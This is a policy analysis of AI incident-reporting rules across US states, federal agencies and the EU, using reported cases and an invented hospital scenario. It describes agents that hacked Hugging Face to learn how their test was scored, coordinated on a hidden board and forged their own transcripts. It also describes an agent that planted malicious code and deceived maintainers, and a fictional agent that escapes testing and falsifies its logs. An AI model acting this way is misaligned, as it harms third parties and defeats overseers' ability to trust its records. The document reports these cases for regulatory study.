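SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a company's compliance with its own framework, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The EU can fine a developer that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request. Under US federal law, anyone who knowingly lies to an agency about something material can face up to five years in prison, even if the statement was voluntary.

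When reporting is voluntary, a developer generally breaks no federal law by telling CAISSI nothing about an incident, but if it sends a detailed account, a prosecutor may later call part of it a lie. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise writing as little as possible. Fixed questions reduce this problem because a blank answer is conspicuous and a developer can safely answer "unknown" when that is true. Agencies should also let companies correct a report without penalty until someone else points out the error.

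### METR's investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited METR to study the attack. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three investigators worked from a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They charged no fee but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as "often-unreliable".

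Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found that OpenAI's report mostly repeated what the company had already told a security conference. He thought the biggest revelation in METR's report was the scale. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched used the hidden message board, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

METR also explained that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. An official reading a brief notice would probably assume that they wanted to steal the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the codes that prove a task solved. They did not use them because they believed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained the wrong way. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never built such a check. Many agents also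 had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not have addressed the cause, but removing the impossible tasks might have.

The agents also researched how to forge or delete their own transcripts. METR found small forgeries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, in which the record showed a different command from the one the agent ran. A company could therefore mislead the government with an honest report based on its logs. Hoefer notes that the October practices call for tamper-resistant logs, and investigators can also compare a developer's records with the victim's.

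OpenAI limited METR's inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned repairs. METR therefore did not examine whether the warnings in May should have stopped the tests, or whether the fixes would work. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, with full editorial independence, and a law to compel it for serious incidents if companies would not agree. The board can demand evidence and writes its own conclusions, but METR could do so only within the scope OpenAI set and subject to OpenAI's redactions.

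### The British institute's 122 test runs

From 25 to 28 July 2026, AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing on cybersecurity challenges acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. The institute investigated and found unsanctioned actions in ten of the 122 runs it examined, or 8%. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the runs covered seven models. Of the 19 actions the institute counted, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with its filters against cyber misuse switched off, took two.

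In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to solve its challenge by planting malicious code in a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented online identities and pressed one of them to approve the code, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. The attempts failed and the institute knows of no harm. In its technical paper, which Willison quotes, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

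Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July had concerned unauthorised access to organisations' systems. The institute's account added an agent that deceived individuals to reach its goal, which the institute called the first time that the risks of autonomy and deception had appeared so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The institute also studied two developers' models together, which neither company could do in its own report. However, the counts of 17 and two cannot be turned into a rate for either model without the number of runs each had, and the 8% is an average over all seven models.

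The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and made it public on 4 August, ten days after the first action. Anthropic's 81-day delay over the Philadelphia tip compares poorly, but the institute had only 122 runs to examine. California's law would not have required the institute to report the incident, because the duty falls on developers and the institute was only testing their models. A law that put the duty on whoever runs the agent would also cover government testers.

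## Coordinating reports owed to several authorities

Even when a law clearly requires one company to report an incident, that company may have to report the same facts to several authorities, and the organisation its model harmed may have to file its own reports.

In an invented case set in February 2027, after New York's RAISE Act has taken effect, the developer Northgate is testing its AI agent Heron 4.2 inside the company with its safeguards off. On 8 February the agent leaves its test environment, enters an Albany hospital's network and copies the records of 3,000 patients. It also writes false entries in the logs Northgate uses to monitor it. Northgate's staff discover the break-in on 10 February and call the hospital the same day. Northgate is publicly listed and sells older models in the EU.

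The deadlines below assume that each period starts on 10 February, unless the table gives another starting point.

| Who reports | Authority | Form | Deadline | Is the report due? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | New York's Department of Financial Services | Short form with four facts | 13 February | Only if the false log entries show materially greater catastrophic risk |
| Northgate | California's Office of Emergency Services | Short form with four facts | 25 February | Only if the false log entries show materially greater catastrophic risk |
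| Northgate | EU AI Office | Report on the harm, later also the chain of events and root cause | 15 February | Unclear, because Heron 4.2 is not on the market |
| Northgate | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Public filing | Four business days after Northgate decides the incident is material | Only if it matters to investors |
| Northgate | CAISSI and the NSA's centre | Account of the agent's action | None | No, voluntary |
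| Northgate | Super Intelligence Force | None specified | "Immediately" | No statute requires it |
| Hospital | New York's Department of Health | Incident notice | 13 February | Only if the incident harms or threatens the hospital's operations |
| Hospital | Federal health department | Online breach form | 11 April | Yes |
| Hospital | New York's attorney general, with letters to patients | Breach notice | 12 March | Yes |
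| Hospital | CISA | Online incident form | 13 February | Not until a pending federal rule takes effect |

Only two of the ten reports are clearly due, and the hospital owes both. Northgate holds the transcripts that could explain why the agent left its test, but it could argue that it doesn't owe anyone a report. If both organisations file all ten reports as a precaution, the authorities will receive some facts many times and still miss others. The next table covers the items that the rules specify, though an agency can always ask for more.

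| Fact | Northgate reports it to | Hospital reports it to |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the break-in | New York, California, EU, SEC | All four authorities |
| Description of what happened | New York, California, EU, SEC | All four authorities |
| Whether the incident involved internal use | New York, California | Nobody |
| Number of patients affected | Nobody, unless the description includes it | Federal health department, attorney general |
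| Why the agent did it | EU, and CAISSI if Northgate volunteers it | Nobody |
| Agent-hours run in the same test | Nobody | Nobody |
| Reference number of the other organisation's report | Nobody | Nobody |

### Duplicates, definitions and gaps

Duplicate reports are a nuisance but cost fairly little. New York's form must collect the same four facts as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so Northgate could send both states the same text. Suppose each report takes 15 hours of drafting and legal review at $400 an hour. Northgate's six reports would take 90 hours and cost $36,000, which is less than 0.01% of the revenue at which either state treats a developer as large. The hospital's four reports would take 60 hours but would be a greater burden, because some of the people writing them would also be securing the network and working out which records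 had left it.

Incompatible definitions are harder to fix and do more damage to the data. Heron's break-in is a control incident under the federal voluntary practices and a breach of health records for the federal health department. It may also be a serious cybersecurity breach under European Union rules, yet not be reportable in California. An official who relied on California's annual totals could miss the break-in, while one who added up every agency's totals would count it several times.

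The reporting periods also start at different points. California's runs from discovery. New York's law requires a report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. If an alert on 9 February had given Northgate's staff good reason to suspect the break-in, New York's deadline would be a day earlier, but California's might not change.

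*Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains why such similar-looking rules can produce this result. It compares six state bills, the EU's code of practice, the safety commitments that leading companies made at Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine require or promise a safety framework, its publication, an assessment of risks and measures to reduce them. According to CSIS, they agree on how to govern a model but disagree on what to govern. For example, the American bills set high thresholds of deaths or damage for a catastrophe, while the EU counts a much broader range of harm.

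A developer can therefore write one safety framework and easily adapt it for most of these regimes. The agreement helps much less with incidents, because the laws differ on the definitions that determine whether a company must report. Michigan's bill would even let the developer decide whether and how to report. CSIS states that companies have longer to report under the EU's rules than under most American bills, but by its own figures the EU's longest period is 15 days, the same as California, Illinois and Massachusetts typically allow.

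CSIS attributes the agreement to the people involved. The same few companies commented on every draft, and some of the same experts worked on both sides of the Atlantic. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, supported a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, then led work on part of the EU code. This is encouraging for efforts to reach a common definition, since the people who would have to agree on it already know one another. But the American bills also became more alike because lawmakers dropped the most disputed provisions, and New York moved quickly to match SB 53 after it passed. The two states' shared definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

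The third fault is that no authority sees the whole event. The federal health department learns how many patients lost their privacy, but nothing about the model. If Northgate files with California, the state learns that a model deceived its developer, but perhaps not which hospital it entered. The files that would explain the break-in are in two places, and more filings of the same kind would not help because no rule requires anyone to combine them.

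California's law allows the state to pass its report to the federal government. New York's financial regulator can share the reports it receives, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Neither is required to share. California's list of recipients also includes "appropriate state agencies", but it is unclear whether another state's agency qualifies, and the list includes no foreign authority.

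### The precedent of cyber incidents

American officials have been trying to solve the same problem for cyberattack reports since 2022, when Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The Act required CISA to write one mandatory reporting rule for organisations such as power companies, banks and hospitals, and set up a council of federal agencies to reduce the overlap between existing rules.

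The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, published the council's findings in September 2023. The council had counted 52 federal reporting requirements in force or proposed, according to the law firm Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Twenty-two agencies ran the 45 already in force, with deadlines from one hour to 60 days. Some communications companies had to report a single incident twice to the same agency. Agencies interpreted reporting thresholds such as "substantial loss" and "serious impact" differently, and they disagreed on whether an event still under investigation was an incident. Robert Silvers, who chaired the council, said that "everybody is desperate for some harmonization and standardization", according to Insurance Journal's *US Federal Agencies Aim to Streamline ‘Hodgepodge’ of Cyber Reporting Rules* (2023).

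The report proposed a model definition, a standard 72-hour period, a common form and shared terms, and suggested that agencies let companies add to their reports later. According to TechTarget (2023), it also recommended a single web portal. Homeland Security could not impose any of this on other agencies, so the report asked Congress to remove the legal obstacles. It mentioned state data breach laws only briefly, although the hospital in Albany would have to comply with one.

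The CIRCIA rule is still unfinished. CISA published a draft in April 2024 that would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). Industry objected to its breadth, cost and overlap with existing duties. CISA missed a target of September 2026 and sent the final text to the White House for review on 1 October, and it was still there on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The rule should take effect early in 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the law, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

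Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside the government can check this until the rule's text is published. Some overlap will remain. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors will still have to report to the Department of War within 72 hours and listed companies to file with the SEC. The SEC adopted its current rule on cyber incidents in 2023, while the council was working on harmonisation, so agencies were adding requirements faster than the council could align the old ones.

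CIRCIA will not close the gap in the hospital case either. The hospital would report that someone had entered its network, because the incident happened to the hospital. Northgate, which operated the agent, would probably not have to report to CISA, because its own systems kept working.

CISA has made faster progress with a voluntary measure. On 9 November it issued a more detailed incident form that uses ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques maintained by the non-profit MITRE. When organisations describe intrusions in the catalogue's terms, CISA can compare their reports, whatever law or motive led them to file. An AI agency could adopt a short list of standard terms for control incidents, such as "used an exposed password" or "altered its own log", without waiting for legislatures to agree on when a report is due.

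### One form with many recipients

A shared form would work best for New York and California. Their forms already match and both states allow amended reports, so Northgate could complete one page on 12 February and tick a box for each state. California would receive its copy 13 days before its deadline, without extra work for the company. The form could include an annex for the EU on the cause of the incident, and another for CAISSI.

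If the shared page took 15 hours and each of the five annexes took three, Northgate would spend 30 hours on the six reports instead of 90. The form should also generate a reference number for Northgate to give the hospital, which would put it on its own reports. An official could then match the patients' data to the agent's transcripts, which would do more good than saving the 60 hours.

Such a form does not change who must report, so if Northgate's lawyers decide that neither state's law applies, the company would not fill in the shared page. The states' requirements may also diverge. Under the RAISE Act, New York's regulator may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements", according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If it added a useful field, such as the model's version, and California did not, the shared page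 would have two versions. The two offices could avoid this by agreeing to consult each other before either changes the form.

A company also has to know who can read its answers. The SEC filing is public, whereas reports to California are confidential. Northgate would write less in a report that investors might read, so the SEC filing should stay separate.

### Accepting another authority's report

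An authority can instead treat a report filed elsewhere as meeting its own requirement. In CounselStack's copy of the law, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that aims to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and whose incident reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer that declares that it intends to follow the designated document then complies with California's reporting section by meeting the federal standard. If the federal standard later becomes weaker, the office must revoke the designation.

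The clause covers guidance documents, which are normally voluntary, but a developer that opts in and then fails to follow the designated guidance breaks California law. The state could therefore give legal force to a federal recommendation, though only for companies that chose to rely on it.

October's federal practices on control incidents would probably not qualify as equivalent, because they set no binding deadline. CIRCIA's rule sets a shorter deadline than California's, but it was written to protect infrastructure against ordinary cyberattacks, not to address catastrophic AI risk. California's equivalence clause also covers only federal documents, so Northgate would still owe California a report even if it reported to New York within 72 hours.

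If the office designated a federal rule, California might stop receiving reports, because the designated rule does not have to require developers to send anything to the state. California could insist on a copy at the same time, as GSA's purchasing clause does, or make an agreement with the federal recipient before designating a rule.

Under CIRCIA's version, an organisation can skip the report to CISA if it has already reported substantially similar information, within a similar time, to a federal agency that has agreed to share with CISA. The hospital's report to the federal health department does not meet the timing condition, since it can arrive as late as 60 days after discovery. Accepting another authority's report works when both authorities need the same facts at about the same speed, so a privacy report cannot serve as an early warning.

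### A lead agency

A lead agency would receive the first notice, send copies to the other authorities and combine the separate accounts of the event. For Heron's break-in, it would have both Northgate's account and the hospital's within about three days, assuming both had to report to it.

CISA is a good candidate to receive the notices because it already handles urgent cyber reports and has contacts in the sectors that agents are likely to damage. But it knows much less than CAISSI about why models misbehave, so it would be better for CISA to receive the notices and warn victims while CAISSI studies the transcripts. The Super Intelligence Force could order the two to cooperate, but it would be a poor place to keep the records, since it may not outlast the president who created it.

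Dividing the work also creates a risk that no one will check that the file is complete, as the Pentagon's incident records showed. The law should make one official responsible for each case until it closes.

The main argument against a single lead agency is that somebody can stop it from publishing. The White House stopped CAISSI from publishing its assessments in June 2026, and a president who disliked a report could do the same with incident data. Automatically sending copies to the states that require reports would make this harder, but it would also make leaks more likely. The risk of leaks is a reason to send each authority only the facts it needs for its job and to keep full transcripts with CAISSI or the developer.

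### Should federal law displace state law?

Congress could end the overlap between state laws by passing one law that overrides them. In 2025 it considered banning state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that provided for lawsuits against state AI laws and possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light national law that would override existing and future state laws.

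On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and, unlike the ban proposed in 2025, replace them with federal duties on frontier developers. CSIS found that those duties follow the same pattern as the states'. The draft has not become law, and its supporters will have to start again in the Congress that meets in January 2027.

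Supporters of displacing state laws want uniform duties and lower costs. They see no reason for developers to learn separate definitions when a model behaves the same way in New York and California and an agent can attack organisations in several states in an afternoon. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes New York's law as creating another unique state standard, even after amendments brought it closer to California's. The agencies best able to judge a weapons risk or an attack on a hospital are also mostly federal.

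The cost of incident reports is a weak argument for coordination at present, judging by Northgate's figure of $36,000. It would be stronger if 30 states wrote 30 definitions. The federal government ended up with 45 cyber requirements in roughly that way. Developers also face other costs, such as audits in Illinois and the charges that fund New York's new office.

Opponents answer that the state laws are the only binding American rules written for frontier AI incidents, and that Congress may replace them with something weaker. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Governor Newsom, when he signed the bill, called it a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework". Governor Hochul of New York claimed that her state's law and California's formed a "unified benchmark", according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.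 The two laws share a definition and a form but set different deadlines.

The difference between New York's and California's reporting deadlines may prove useful. By comparing New York's early reports with California's later ones on the same incidents, officials can see how much the early ones got wrong and whether the later ones were better. A federal law that set a single deadline now would prevent this comparison. Illinois's audits will similarly test whether outside checks find incidents that developers missed.

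CSIS calls the state laws a strategic asset that Congress can build on. Its finding that the laws resemble one another does not depend on the politics of one co-author, who now advises the Socialists and Democrats in the European Parliament and might be expected to sympathise with regulation. If the laws are nearly the same, the resemblance can support displacing them, since little experimentation would be lost, or leaving them in place, since they cost companies little money.

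The dispute is therefore over what Congress would put in place of the state rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) warns against copying SB 53 unchanged, because the law has no good way to be kept current, and argues that a federal agency should be able to set and revise standards. Making SB 53 the national maximum would also freeze its narrow definition of an incident. ARI's blueprint proposes a federal minimum instead. A developer that met the federal duty would satisfy any equal or weaker state duty, and states could still demand more. This would remove duplicate duties, but companies would still face different rules wherever a state went above the minimum.

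California's SB 53 already allows a federal standard to replace its incident-reporting requirement, provided the standard is at least as strict and the state designates it. Congress therefore needs to override that part of the law only if it wants a weaker duty or doesn't trust the state to make the designation. If other states adopted the same clause, developers would have a uniform duty, and each state's rule would remain binding until its replacement was working.

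State duties should lapse on the day the federal recipient starts accepting compulsory reports, not on the day the president signs the bill. Congress passed CIRCIA in March 2022, and the federal rule was still a draft in March 2025. If the law had suspended state rules on cyber incidents for those three years, the suspension would have ended before the federal rule was final. A new AI law that left the details to an agency could take as long to put into effect.

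### Exchange between countries

Federal law would not affect any report Northgate might have to make to the EU. The EU AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries once they have a suitable confidentiality agreement. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, the bodies with the most technical knowledge, may fall outside that provision because they are not regulators.

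In late 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release, and that November they joined eight other members in an international network. Such cooperation suits test methods, because the institutes could agree on one set of tasks and one scoring rule so that a developer did not face a different test in each country. It suits incident reports less well. The institutes rely on developers' goodwill for access, and a developer that voluntarily reports an incident to CAISI, the American institute, may object if CAISI shares the report with another government.

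The institutes could still exchange warnings without naming anyone. After Heron's break-in, CAISSI could tell the others within days how the agent left its test environment and altered its logs, and each could check its test systems for the same weakness. The OECD's common criteria for AI incidents would give them shared terms for the basic facts. Britain might gain most, because it has no law that makes frontier developers report incidents. It could also share its own findings. The UK institute's tests produced 19 unsanctioned actions in July 2026, and an American tester using a similar set-up would have wanted to know about them before its next run.
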